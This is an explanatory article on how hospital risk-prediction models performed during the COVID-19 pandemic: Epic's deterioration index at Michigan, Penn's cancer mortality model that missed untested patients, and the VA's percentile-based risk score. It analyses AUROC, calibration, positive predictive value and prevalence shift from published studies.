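In March 2020, Reuter reports, Michigan expected three times as many patients as its 1,000 beds could hold, and it planned a field hospital on an indoor running track for those who were stable. Two weeks before the planned opening, it chose the index to help identify patients at risk of deteriorating. The hospital needed to know which patients would soon need intensive care and which almost certainly would not.

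Singh, Valley and colleagues (2021) tested the index for both purposes in *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients*. They studied 392 hospital stays by adults with COVID-19 who entered Michigan's ordinary wards between March 9 and May 20, 2020. In 103 of the stays (26%), the patient later needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. The index's AUROC was 0.79 (plausible range 0.74 to 0.84).

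For the high-risk group, intensive care doctors on the team chose a threshold of 68.8. Patients reached it in 14% of stays, or about 55, and 74% of those patients deteriorated. But sensitivity was only 39%, so about 63 of the 103 deteriorating patients would never have triggered an alert. For the deteriorating patients who reached the threshold, the median warning was 24 hours, but a quarter had 1.4 hours or less.

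The low-risk threshold was of limited use. The team took the 286 patients who were still in hospital after 48 hours and had not yet deteriorated. Among those whose score had never exceeded 37.9, 90% remained free of the outcome, compared with 81% of all 286, so a low score lowered a patient's estimated risk only from 19% to 10%. The AUROC in this group of 286 was 0.65. The paper reports that 14 patients, or 13%, fell below the threshold, which can't be right because 14 is 5% of 286. Its other figures imply that about 50 did.

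Most patients fell between the two thresholds, where Singh and colleagues concluded that the score had limited value. They found no single threshold with both high sensitivity and high PPV. They also chose the thresholds using the same patients on whom they measured performance, which tends to make performance look better than it would be on new patients.

It is also unclear whether staff acted on the scores. According to the paper, clinicians could not see them. But STAT reported in April, during the study period, that Michigan's clinicians were using the thresholds on rounds and in a command center, and Reuter reports that rapid response teams used the score to help decide whom to check. If they did, a high score could have prompted a transfer to intensive care, which would then have counted as a correct prediction. It could also have helped staff prevent a transfer, in which case it would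 have counted as a false alarm.

The team also checked for bias, because 43% of the stays were by Black patients and researchers had found bias against Black patients in other commercial models. Scores did not differ by race or sex, and the AUROC was similar across groups defined by age, sex and race, but the groups were too small to rule out differences. Scores did not always match outcomes. White patients and patients with depression or metastatic cancer deteriorated more often than others but did not score higher, while patients with chronic lung disease scored higher but did not clearly deteriorate more often.

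### Why the ranking held up and the thresholds did not

A second Michigan study, *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* (Cummings, Ansari and colleagues, 2021), compared the index's performance on 607 hospital stays by COVID-19 patients in 2020 with its performance on 21,740 stays in 2019. Based on each patient's highest score, the AUROC was 0.802 for the COVID-19 group and 0.803 for the 2019 group. Deterioration was nearly five times as common among the COVID-19 patients (20.6% compared with 4.2%).

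The ranking probably still worked because many illnesses cause similar warning signs. A patient who is breathing fast, needs oxygen and is becoming confused is in danger whether the cause is bacterial pneumonia, heart failure or a new virus. The index had no input for COVID-19, but its inputs could detect failing lungs, the main way the virus harmed patients.

A model can keep the right order and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose a new disease makes the outcome more common but leaves its warning signs unchanged, which is the strict form of prevalence shift. Every patient's odds of the outcome are then multiplied by the same number:

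new odds = old odds × (overall odds in the new group / overall odds in the old group)

For the two Michigan groups, the multiplier is (0.206 / 0.794) / (0.042 / 0.958), or about 5.9. A patient whose true risk was 10% under the old conditions had odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 5.9 gives odds of about 0.66 to 1, or a risk of about 40%. The ranking of patients by risk stays the same, so the AUROC is unchanged, but a model that still reports 10% for this patient is giving about a quarter of the true risk.

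The PPV at a given threshold also depends on prevalence. Cummings and colleagues tested a threshold of 64.8, taken from an early version of Singh's analysis, on the COVID-19 patients. Sensitivity was 44.8%, specificity 91.7% and PPV 58.3%. The table below combines the same sensitivity and specificity with the 2019 prevalence to show the effect of prevalence alone.

| Per 1,000 patients | COVID-19 patients (20.6% deteriorate) | Same threshold at 2019 prevalence (4.2%) |
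|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 206 | 42 |
| Correct flags | 92 | 19 |
| Missed patients | 114 | 23 |
| False flags | 66 | 80 |
| PPV | 58% | 19% |

The PPV is three times as high in the COVID-19 group, yet the model misses five times as many patients.

In practice, sensitivity and specificity probably changed as well. Michigan's COVID-19 patients crossed almost the same threshold more often than the patients in Stanford's validation, most of whom did not have the virus. This was true both of patients who later deteriorated and of those who did not. The comparison is rough because the two hospitals counted different events as deterioration, but a disease that raised most patients' scores would produce this pattern.

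The index was not well calibrated to begin with, so the pandemic can't have ruined its calibration. Singh and colleagues found that the score, read as a percentage, overestimated risk in COVID-19 patients, even though the higher prevalence of deterioration should have pushed the error toward underestimation. Byrd and colleagues also found overestimation in general patients at eight Minnesota-area hospitals in early 2021. Because a score of 60 never meant a 60% risk, each hospital had to work out for itself what a given score implied.

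Cummings and colleagues also compared the index with two alternatives. PICTURE, a model the team had built at Michigan, had an AUROC of 0.895 in COVID-19 patients, but it had an advantage because it was trained on earlier patients from the same hospital. NEWS had an AUROC of 0.773 in COVID-19 patients and 0.797 in other patients, so the index was only slightly better than a formula that anyone could inspect.

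### A much lower result from the same hospital

The index did not rank risk well in every group of COVID-19 patients. *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration* (Mu, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 500 COVID-19 hospitalizations at Michigan in 2020 and found an AUROC of only 0.63 (plausible range 0.57 to 0.69).

The difference probably comes from the choice of patients and outcome. Mu and colleagues included only patients who needed extra oxygen and had an early chest X-ray. This excluded patients who were breathing well on their own, who are the easiest to rank as low risk. The outcome was also broader because it included heated high-flow oxygen, which accounted for about four fifths of the deteriorations among the study's COVID-19 patients. The index records whether a patient needs oxygen but not how much, and the amount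 matters when predicting who will need more.

M-CURES, a Michigan model with only about eight inputs, including the oxygen flow rate, could rank these patients, with an AUROC of 0.80 on the same 500 hospitalizations. The index did even worse at finding patients who were safe to move. It could put only 0.7% of patients in its low-risk group if 90% of that group were to avoid deterioration. Its AUROC of 0.79 for everyone admitted with COVID-19 was therefore a poor guide to how well it would rank those already on oxygen.

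### When COVID-19 itself changed

The results of testing a model on COVID-19 patients did not stay reliable for long, because those patients also changed. Castro, McCoy and Perlis (2021) showed this with a different model in *Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool*. They built it using demographic details, existing illnesses and blood results from 1,877 COVID-19 admissions to six hospitals in eastern Massachusetts between March and early June 2020. They then ran it unchanged on 2,892 admissions to the same hospitals up to January 2021.

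| | First wave | Later admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 11.1% | 5.8% |
| Needed a ventilator | 6.9% | 2.4% |
| AUROC for death | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| PPV for death | 46% | 22% |
| AUROC for severe illness | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| PPV for severe illness | 55% | 25% |

The threshold was the score that had marked the riskiest fifth of patients in the first wave. The ranking barely changed, but the share of flags that were correct (positive predictive value, PPV) fell by more than half. Castro and colleagues attribute this drop to the fall in deaths and ventilation, and their figures support this explanation. In the first wave, the model's sensitivity for severe illness was about 55% and its specificity about 87%. At the later prevalence of 8.3%, those values give a PPV of 28%, close to the 25% they observed.

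The researchers suggest that recalibrating such a model could keep it useful. The model was worse at ranking patients under 50 by risk, but only 17 of them became severely ill in the later period, so that estimate is uncertain.

### The index at other hospitals

For a 2026 meta-analysis, Patel and colleagues searched for independent tests of Epic's models published between January 2018 and August 2025 and found 22 studies, seven of them on the index. They treated each hospital or patient group within a study as a separate result, which gave 15 results for the index from 542,983 encounters. The index's pooled AUROC was 0.79, close to the 0.80 they calculated from Epic's own figures. As with the sepsis model, the pooled AUROCs for the readmission and end-of-life models (0.70 and 0.76) were below the ranges Epic reported.

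The index's AUROC varied widely around the average, from 0.63 to 0.85. Patel and colleagues estimate that 97% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Two thirds of the encounters come from Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), who studied seven Yale hospitals. Even within that health system, the AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85.

The pooled figure may also be somewhat high, because the meta-analysis leaves out the study by Byrd and colleagues, which found an AUROC of 0.69 per stay across eight hospitals. The study also reports that in late 2022 Epic switched from evaluating the index on the highest score in each stay to evaluating it on every prediction, because this better matched what clinicians experience. Epic's reported AUROC then fell from 0.80 to 0.71.

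Patel and colleagues advise caution about studies limited to COVID-19 patients and rate Singh's study at high risk of selection bias. Their concern makes sense for a hospital that wants to know how the index will perform on its general wards, but in 2020 hospitals needed to know how it performed on COVID-19 patients, so those patients were the right sample. The more serious weakness is that all three results for COVID-19 patients come from Michigan and cover overlapping periods. The meta-analysis obscures this by listing the study of 500 hospitalizations under the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where its first author worked.

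### The case for using it, and the risks

Doctors in March 2020 had little experience of COVID-19 and expected to run out of beds. The index was already calculating scores for their patients, and a physician who saw a high score could examine the patient and disregard the score. Singh told Reuter that "we had to go with the score we had".

That argument is strongest for high scores. If a nurse checks on a patient because of a high score and the patient turns out to be well, the nurse has lost only a few minutes. The danger was that staff might feel reassured when a patient had no high score, even though about six in ten of the patients who deteriorated never had one.

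Acting on low scores was far riskier. If Michigan had sent 100 low-scoring patients to the field hospital, about 10 would have been expected to deteriorate there, away from full intensive care. Singh said his team did not think the threshold was good enough to base decisions on, though they would have considered using it if patients had far exceeded capacity. The hospital never had to make that choice.

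The emergency also does not explain why there was no published evidence. Epic had released the index three years earlier, and Michigan had been calculating scores for all its inpatients since late 2018, so the index could have been tested on ordinary patients before the virus arrived. Testing during the pandemic was possible too. Michigan had results on 200 patients by late April, and NYU Langone was planning a trial of its own COVID-19 model in which doctors would receive alerts for only some patients, chosen at random.

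Singh said in April 2020 that only a trial could show whether the index was saving lives. The later Stanford study of alerts and team meetings does not show that consulting the score on rounds or in a command center helped patients with COVID-19.

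## The Penn cancer mortality model: high-risk patients missed when blood tests stopped

A mortality model at the University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics began to flag fewer patients while Michigan's nurses were complaining of too many sepsis alerts. Researchers later found that the Penn model had also missed a larger share of the patients who died, partly because more patients had no recent blood tests in their records and the model gave nearly all such patients a very low risk.

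### Prompts for a difficult conversation

The model, called Conversation Connect, estimates the chance that a cancer outpatient will die within 180 days. Most people with cancer die without a recorded conversation about the care they want near the end of life, partly because oncologists tend to overestimate how long their patients will live. Penn uses the model to prompt those conversations earlier.

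Every Thursday, a program estimates the mortality risk of everyone who has an appointment the following week. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) describes how each clinician then gets an email linking to a list of up to six patients with the highest predicted risks. The clinician also gets a text message on the morning of each listed patient's visit. The list excludes patients whose predicted risk is below 10%.

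In a randomized trial at nine clinics in 2019, the prompts raised the share of high-risk visits that led to a recorded conversation from 3.6% to 15.2%. The clinicians also received feedback comparing them with their colleagues, so the increase can't be attributed to the model alone. Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, followed the trial up to April 2020 and found that the effect lasted. Among patients who died, the share given cancer drugs in their last two weeks was 7.5% with the prompts and 10.4% without them. Hospice use, intensive care and deaths in hospital did not clearly differ. Conversations with patients the model had not flagged also became more common, but only from 0.9% to 3.0% of visits.

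*Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Manz and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team built the model from the records of patients seen in 2016. It is a gradient boosting model and, like Epic's newer sepsis model, is made up of decision trees. Its 559 inputs include age, counts of diagnosis codes and the results of common laboratory tests from the previous 180 days. The most important input is the latest level of albumin, a blood protein, which averaged 3.7 grams per deciliter in patients who died within six months and 4.0 in the others.

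The model did well when tested on new patients. *Trajectories of mortality risk among patients with cancer and associated end-of-life utilization* (Parikh, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.89 and a sensitivity of 67% at the 10% threshold.

### Fewer flags in 2020

The evidence that the model missed high-risk patients comes from *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The study covered 237,336 visits by 34,666 patients to 18 Penn cancer clinics in 2019 and 2020, and divided the visits into three periods.

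| | Jan 2019–Feb 2020 | Mar–May 2020 | Jun–Dec 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 141,969 | 27,582 | 67,785 |
| Telemedicine visits | 0.01% | 20.0% | 26.4% |
| Visits with no blood tests in the previous six months | 17.7% | 19.8% | 24.1% |
| Average predicted risk of death | 13.2% | about 12% | 11.0% |
| Died within six months of the visit | 7.4% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| Visits flagged as high risk | 34.7% | not given | 28.2% |
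| Deaths the model missed (false negative rate) | 41.0% | not given | 57.5% |

Patients' ages, races, insurance and number of other illnesses barely changed. The researchers also describe mortality as similar across the periods, but it fell by a percentage point, so some reduction in flags was appropriate.

The team used an interrupted time series to separate the effect of the pandemic from earlier trends. This method fits one straight line to the monthly figures before an event and another to those after it, then measures the step between the lines and the change in slope. The team excluded March to May 2020 as a transition period. Before the pandemic, the share of visits flagged was already falling by 0.26 percentage points a month. It then dropped by 6.7 points, and from June it rose by 0.83 points a month.

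The pandemic's effect looks shorter in these figures than in the averages. If the step is placed in June 2020, the flagged share on these lines is about 25% that month and about 30% in December. The old downward trend, extended to December, would also have reached about 30%. On this reading, roughly half of the difference between 34.7% and 28.2% came from a decline that began before the pandemic, and the extra loss had disappeared by the end of the year. Straight lines through seven months of data are only a rough guide, but Parikh and colleagues also write that scores had begun to return to normal by late 2020. They argue that ordinary drift would not have produced such a sudden drop, which is a good reason to attribute the step to the pandemic.

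The rise in missed deaths is harder to interpret. To calculate it, the team included only patients seen in one of the two main periods but not the other, and used each patient's first visit in that period. Patients in the later group, seen after June 2020 but not in the 14 months before the pandemic, were therefore either new to the clinics or returning after a long gap. Their records would often have contained little for the model to use. The earlier group could include people who had attended for years, because their first visit in the data was only their first since January 2019.

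In a second calculation, which used a random visit for each patient, the false negative rate rose from 28.5% to 40.2%. That is an increase of 11.7 points, compared with 16.5 in the main analysis. The choice of visit also affected the rate before the pandemic, which was almost 13 points lower in the second calculation. The model missed a larger share of deaths in 2020 by either calculation, but some of the increase may come from comparing established patients with new ones.

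### How a missing test becomes a low score

Penn's model needed a value for every input, so the team replaced missing test results with the median and missing counts with zero. The model therefore treated a patient with no blood tests as having typical results and a test count of zero.

In 2016, a large share of the patients who had gone six months without a blood test had probably finished treatment and were doing well. A model trained on their records would learn to treat the absence of tests as a good sign. This may explain why untested patients' scores were so low and uniform in late 2020. Their predicted risk averaged 1.5%, with the middle half of scores between 1.2% and 1.4%, while patients with at least one test averaged 14.0%. A seriously ill patient who had not been tested therefore had almost no chance of reaching the 10% threshold.

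The effect of missing tests on the average score can be worked out from these figures. The share of visits without tests rose by 6.4 points, and each such visit scored 12.5 points lower on average:

(0.241 − 0.177) × (14.0 − 1.5) = 0.8 percentage points

The average score fell by 2.2 points in all, so the shift from tested to untested patients accounts for a little over a third of the fall. Most of the rest came from patients who were tested, whose average score fell from about 16% to 14%. They may have had fewer tests or fewer recent diagnosis codes than before, or they may have been healthier. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

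Telemedicine had little direct effect on the average score. In late 2020, the average was 10.3% for remote visits and 11.2% for in-person visits. About a quarter of visits were remote, so that gap would lower the overall average by only about 0.2 percentage points. Telemedicine may have had a larger indirect effect by reducing blood tests.

The model's six-month window also delayed the effect. A patient who skipped tests in April still had January or February results on record, and these counted toward the score until summer. This probably explains why the share of visits without tests rose only to 19.8% in the spring, during stay-at-home orders, and reached 24.1% later.

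The researchers checked whether a change in the mix of patients could explain the missing tests. They fitted a second model to pre-pandemic data to predict who would be tested, based on patients' demographics and illnesses. It predicted tests for 81.2% of the later visits, but only about 76% had them. Similar patients were being tested less often, which is covariate shift.

There may also have been concept shift. If a missing test once meant that a patient was well, but in 2020 sometimes meant that a sick patient was afraid to come in, then a missing test indicated a higher risk of death than before. But untested patients may also have been healthier than the rest, since oncologists had good reason to postpone tests for those who needed them least. In that case, many of the low scores were right. Comparing the death rate among untested patients before and during the pandemic would help show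 which explanation is correct, but Parikh and colleagues do not report this comparison. They acknowledge that they could not measure how far patients' cancers had spread or how well patients could carry out daily activities.

Missing tests are also unlikely to explain all the extra missed deaths. If the additional 6.4% of patients without tests were as likely to die as everyone else, they would account for about 6% of deaths. Missing every one of those deaths would lower the model's sensitivity by about 4 points, but the reported fall was 16.5 points. These patients could account for the whole fall only if they died at more than four times the average rate. The calculation is rough because the share without tests may have been higher in the group used to measure sensitivity, especially if many were new patients. Still, it suggests that the smaller declines in other patients' scores also contributed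 to the fall.

### Steady accuracy in the published paper

The team posted its preprint in March 2022 and published the peer-reviewed version that November as *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022). The published summary still reports the main finding, a "substantial and sustained decline" in the identification of high-risk patients, and says the fall in laboratory testing may have contributed. It adds that calibration and overall discrimination did not markedly decline. The preprint had concluded that performance "declined substantially", but it did not report calibration or overall discrimination for the pandemic period.

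The two conclusions are compatible because the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 70 will die within six months, and a model flags 40 of those 70. If the predicted risk for 12 of the 40 fell from 12% to 9%, below the threshold, the model would flag only 28, and its sensitivity would drop from 57% to 40%. But those 12 patients would still score higher than most survivors. If 5% of survivors had scores between 9% and 12%, the AUROC would fall by less than 0.01.

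If missing tests had instead lowered those 12 patients' scores to about 1.3%, they would have ranked below most survivors, and the AUROC would have fallen by roughly 0.1, which would be hard to overlook. A steady AUROC therefore fits better with many patients falling just below the threshold than with many dying patients losing all their test results.

The model's calibration changed little because deaths and predictions fell together. The observed death rate divided by the average predicted risk was 0.56 before the pandemic (7.4 / 13.2) and 0.58 in late 2020 (6.4 / 11.0), so the model overestimated risk by a similar factor in both periods. Physician's Weekly reported that in the team's earlier test, the model was well calibrated for patients with a risk of 10% or less but overestimated the risk of those above that level. When both groups are averaged together, inflated scores for high-risk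 patients can hide missed deaths among low-risk patients.

Other models showed a similar pattern. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* tested models that predict death in hospital after surgery, which happens to about 1% of patients. For one type of model, the AUROC barely changed during the pandemic, but the trade-off between finding deaths and avoiding false alarms became much worse. The AUROC of a national risk score at the US Department of Veterans Affairs also stayed steady, but the score's flags became less reliable.

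But the AUROC sometimes changes. *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* describes a model that predicts death within three months. Its AUROC across all the organization's patients fell in late spring 2020, when staff were postponing visits or moving them to telemedicine, and rose again that summer. The researchers saw no clear pattern among patients with metastatic solid tumors, perhaps because that group changed less.

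### A failure that produces silence

When a model sends too many alerts, the people who receive them can complain. Penn's clinicians had nothing comparable to react to, because if the model wrongly gave a patient a 4% risk, her name was left off the list and her clinician got no text on the morning of her visit, the same as for a patient who was doing well.

The lists might not have looked shorter either. A clinician with nine high-risk patients in a week saw six names, and would still have seen six if the model had flagged only seven. Across all the clinics, the model would have flagged about 4,400 more visits between June and December 2020 if the flagged share had stayed at 34.7%, though part of that gap reflects the earlier downward trend and the lower death rate.

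Learning that a patient had died would not have helped clinicians much in noticing a missing prompt. The model predicts death within six months, so a clinician might find out in November that a patient seen in June had been at high risk. By then, few people would remember whether a prompt had arrived. Deaths without a prompt were also not unusual. In the long-term trial by Manz and colleagues, the model had not flagged 622 of the 1,417 patients who died.

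Some of those patients may have been hard to identify at any time. The 2021 study of risk trajectories covered 3,280 patients who died between January 2018 and May 2020, mostly before the pandemic. For 36% of them, the predicted risk typically stayed low until about 30 days before death and then rose sharply. These patients were less likely to enter hospice and more likely to die in hospital than those whose risk had risen steadily. Parikh and colleagues suggest that fewer visits and tests may have kept some scores low, though patients with frequent visits could follow the same pattern. They warn that relying too heavily on the model could delay care for such patients. The pandemic may therefore have worsened an existing weakness in the model.

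A missed prompt can cause harm, but the harm is limited because the model does not decide treatment and an oncologist who knows a patient well can ask about end-of-life wishes without a prompt. In the trial, however, clinicians recorded such conversations at only 3% of visits with unflagged patients. A patient the model missed could easily receive chemotherapy in her last weeks that she would have declined if asked.

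### Whether Penn noticed

The preprint, a retrospective analysis, gives no sign that anyone at Penn noticed the change while it was happening, and it mentions no warning, complaint or pause. Results for the last visits could not have been complete until the end of June 2021 because they required six months of follow-up. But the number of flags and the number of patients without blood tests were available every week, and a simple count of either could have revealed a problem in the summer of 2020. The preprint does not report whether the hospital kept such counts.

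The prompts remained in use. *Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication*, a protocol published by Takvorian, Bekelman and colleagues in September 2021, describes a new trial at ten Penn sites with about 5,500 high-risk patients. It describes the prompts as part of usual care and includes telemedicine visits. It excludes clinicians who treat only leukemia or bone marrow transplant patients, partly because the model performs poorly in those groups. The protocol does not mention the pandemic's effect on the scores or any retraining, although Parikh was its senior author and posted the preprint on drift five months later. *Using the Translational Science Benefits Model to assess the impact*, a later account of the research program, confirms that the trial's comparison group received prompts about high-risk patients but does not specify whether the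 model had changed.

The preprint urges hospitals to consider retraining such models, without saying that Penn had done so. In 2019, the team had written that such models could be "relatively easily retrained" as cancer survival changed. But a model retrained on records from mid-2020 might have treated missing tests as a sign of risk, and then flagged too many healthy patients once routine testing resumed. The scores were already recovering by the end of 2020. Retraining would also have taken time, because the team would have had to wait six months to learn which patients had died.

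## The Veterans Affairs risk score: steady accuracy, more false positives

The Penn model flagged fewer patients in 2020. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) calculates a risk score for more than 5 million people. This score could not fail the same way, because it ranks veterans against one another and the VA treats the top tenth as high risk. The number of flags therefore stayed the same, but fewer of the flagged veterans were hospitalized or died. The study's figures suggest this happened because hospitalization or death became less common overall. Much of that decline came too early for the pandemic to explain it, although the researchers, including two from the Penn study, linked the change mainly to the pandemic.

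### A score reported as a percentile

The Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score estimates a veteran's risk of hospitalization or death. *A machine learning approach to identify distinct subgroups of veterans at risk* (Parikh, Linn and colleagues, 2021) reports that the VA developed the score in 2010 to find high-risk patients early. About 1,000 clinicians, care managers and other staff were looking up scores at least 5,000 times a month.

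The model is a logistic regression whose inputs include age, diagnoses, medications, vital signs, blood results and recent use of health care. Every week, the VA runs it on all veterans enrolled in its primary care who are not in hospital. The score has several versions, and the one discussed here predicts hospitalization or death within 90 days. The VA trained this version on records from 2016 and began using it in January 2019.

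The program then ranks veterans by predicted risk and converts each rank into a percentile from 0 to 99. A score of 90 or more puts a veteran in the top tenth. Hutchins, Thorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Two-year change in latent classes of comorbidity among high-risk Veterans*, say this cut-off is widely used in the VA to decide who is eligible for programs for patients with complex needs.

A percentile shows how a veteran's risk compares with others' but not how likely the outcome is. *Patient Characteristics Associated With Occurrence of Preoperative Goals-of-Care Conversations* reports that a veteran with a score of 80 has a 13.6% chance of admission and a 4.1% chance of death in the next year. Those risks can change while the score stays at 80.

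Percentiles make planning easier, because a care program with a fixed number of nurses knows how many veterans will qualify. But they also keep the number of flags at a tenth of all veterans in the VA, so counting flags would not have revealed a problem there the way it would have exposed the changes at Michigan and Penn.

### What changed between 2016 and 2020

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 27.8 million observations from 7.2 million veterans. The study took each veteran's last score in December of every year from 2016 to 2020 and checked what happened over the next 90 days. It used the same formula for all the scores, so the results do not reflect any change to the model.

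The first five rows of this table show their results as shares of all veterans. The last three rows follow from those figures.

| December scores from | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had the outcome | 3.76% | 3.88% | 3.89% | 3.13% | 2.97% |
| Flagged, had the outcome | 1.82% | 1.87% | 1.84% | 1.57% | 1.42% |
| Flagged, no outcome | 8.17% | 8.13% | 8.15% | 8.42% | 8.57% |
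| Not flagged, had the outcome | 1.94% | 2.01% | 2.04% | 1.56% | 1.54% |
| Not flagged, no outcome | 88.05% | 87.98% | 87.95% | 88.43% | 88.45% |
| Accuracy | 89.87% | 89.85% | 89.79% | 90.00% | 89.87% |
| Sensitivity | 48% | 48% | 47% | 50% | 48% |
| PPV | 18.2% | 18.7% | 18.4% | 15.7% | 14.2% |

Kolla and colleagues put the PPV at 18.3% in the first year and 14.3% in the last, slightly above the values in the table because of rounding. They estimate that the change produced 18,288 more false positives, an increase of about 4% on the 450,000 or so the score was already producing each year. The four-point fall in PPV means that the share of flags that were correct fell by more than a fifth.

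The AUROC remained stable. Accuracy, the share of all veterans whom the score correctly flagged or correctly left unflagged, was 89.87% in both the first year and the last. The share correctly flagged fell by 0.40 percentage points, and the share correctly left unflagged rose by the same amount.

Accuracy could hardly have moved, as a little algebra shows:

accuracy = 1 − flagged share − prevalence × (1 − 2 × sensitivity)

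The score always flags about 10% of veterans. Its sensitivity was close to 50%, so it missed about as many cases as it caught, and its total errors roughly equaled the number of veterans flagged. Accuracy therefore stays near 90% however common the outcome is. Accuracy is also a poor measure of the score's usefulness, since a rule that flagged nobody would have been right for 96.2% of veterans in 2016 and 97.0% in 2020.

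### Why more of the flags were wrong

When the flagged share is fixed, the usual formula for PPV becomes simpler:

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / flagged share

For 2016, this gives 0.484 × 3.76 / 9.99, or 18.2%. With the same sensitivity but the 2020 prevalence, the PPV would have been 0.484 × 2.97 / 9.99, or 14.4%. The actual 2020 PPV was 14.2%. The lower prevalence therefore accounts for about 3.8 points of the 4.0-point drop, and a slight loss of sensitivity accounts for the rest.

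Even a perfect score would have had a lower PPV in 2020 than in 2016, because a smaller share of veterans had the outcome. If the top tenth had included every veteran who went on to have the outcome, the PPV would have fallen from 37.6% to 29.7%.

The model did start to overestimate risk. In 2016, its average predicted risk was 3.7%, and 3.8% of veterans had the outcome. Its December 2019 scores averaged 3.9%, but only 3.1% of veterans had the outcome, an overestimate of about a quarter. The error was about as large a year later. Kolla and colleagues found that predicted risks matched outcomes poorly among the veterans with the highest predicted risks, who matter most for decisions about care.

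Correcting the probabilities would not have changed who got flagged. As Kolla and colleagues point out, standard recalibration methods keep patients in the same order, so every veteran would keep the same percentile. The VA could instead recalibrate the model and flag everyone above a fixed risk. Fewer veterans would then qualify when the outcome became rarer, and a larger share of the flags would be correct. But care programs' caseloads would vary from year to year, and the programs would miss some of the patients they now reach.

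### How much of the fall came from the pandemic

Kolla and colleagues conclude that the score was fairly stable before the pandemic and changed markedly during it. They base this on PPV, which did not change significantly between the 2016 and 2018 scores, fell by 1.4 points between the 2019 and 2020 scores, and fell by 4.0 points over the whole period.

These comparisons skip the year with the largest drop, from 18.4% in the December 2018 scores to 15.7% in the December 2019 scores. That drop makes up about two thirds of the total, but it falls between the "before" and "during" periods.

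The pandemic had little time to affect the outcomes that the December 2019 scores predicted, because the 90-day follow-up ended in late March 2020. MDedge's *Non–COVID-19 VA Hospital Admissions Drop During the Pandemic* reports that 42% fewer patients entered VA hospitals between March 11 and April 21 than in the previous six weeks. Only the first two or three weeks of that drop fell within the 90 days. A 42% drop over those weeks would lower admissions for the full 90 days by roughly 7% to 9%. The outcome rate was 20% lower than a year earlier, so the pandemic probably explains less than half of that decline.

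Some of the false positives may have been veterans who were admitted to hospitals outside the VA. From 2019, a federal law called the MISSION Act made it easier for veterans to get outside care at the VA's expense. *Growth of Community Outpatient Care in the Veterans Affairs System* found that emergency and urgent visits to outside providers rose by 129% between the 2018 and 2021 fiscal years, while those at VA sites rose by 2%. Hutchins and colleagues describe the score as predicting admission to a VA hospital. If Kolla and colleagues counted only VA admissions, a flagged veteran admitted to a local hospital with pneumonia would appear in their data as a false positive. They do not specify which hospitals they counted.

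This explanation also has a weakness, because the move to outside hospitals began years before the new law. In five states, *Health Care Access Expansions and Use of Veterans Affairs and Other Hospitals* found that VA hospitalizations fell by 14% between 2012 and 2017, while VA-paid stays at other hospitals rose by 26%. Yet the outcome rate in the drift study rose slightly between the 2016 and 2018 scores. The law would have had to speed up the move considerably to cause a 20% fall in one year, and none of these studies tested whether it did.

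The pandemic more convincingly explains the smaller drop in the December 2020 scores, whose 90-day period ran through the winter. However, the veterans were not necessarily healthier. Hutchins and colleagues followed nearly a million high-risk veterans from 2018 and a similar number from 2020 for a year each. The share admitted to hospital fell from 24.0% to 20.0%, but the share who died rose from 8.4% to 9.1%.

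Fear of infection probably kept some sick veterans at home. MDedge reports that admissions fell by 52% for strokes and 40% for heart attacks, and the researchers behind the figures doubted that the diseases themselves had become less common. A veteran who was correctly rated high-risk but survived a heart attack at home would count as a false positive.

The study can't settle these questions because it uses only one score a year, from December. None of its 90-day periods covers April to late December 2020, so it misses most of the time when hospital use was most disrupted. It also can't show in which month the PPV began to fall, or whether it recovered after March 2021. Kolla and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure changes within a year, and say they used only December scores because data and computing power were limited.

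*Automated EHR score to predict COVID-19 outcomes* (Osborne, Veigulis and colleagues, 2020) covers part of the missing period, with 6,591 veterans who tested positive between March and May 2020. It used each veteran's score from before infection, in the version that predicts death within a year. The score's AUROC was 0.80 for death, 0.73 for hospital admission and 0.63 for needing a ventilator. It could therefore rank veterans by their risk of dying from COVID-19, even though the VA trained it before the disease existed. Much of that ability may have come from age, since the higher-scoring half averaged 73 years old and the lower-scoring half 52.

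### The inputs that shifted

The pandemic changed the model's inputs. Kolla and colleagues found marked shifts in 19 of them between the 2016 and 2020 scores. These covered office visits, telephone consultations, hospital admissions, days in hospital, blood pressure, pulse, breathing rate and two blood tests. Veterans' priority status, which affects their access to VA care, also shifted. Diagnoses and prescriptions changed little.

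To test whether these inputs had caused the drift, the researchers retrained the model on the 2016 records, first without any of the inputs and then leaving out one type at a time. The drift was no smaller on any measure.

That result would be surprising if the shifted inputs had caused most of the fall in PPV, but it is expected if the outcome simply became rarer. The timing also suggests that the inputs were not the main cause, since most of them shifted between the 2019 and 2020 scores, after the larger part of the fall. Kolla and colleagues still list the inputs as a possible second cause, because many small effects can add up. They also note that they did not measure concept shift, such as a change in what a recent hospital stay implies about a veteran's risk.

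Flagging by percentile may have protected the score from some of this covariate shift. If missing blood tests lower every veteran's predicted risk by a similar amount, the ranking doesn't change and the same veterans are flagged. Penn's model used a fixed threshold, so it lacked this protection. The VA score missed about half of the cases in every year.

### A quality measure that depends on the score

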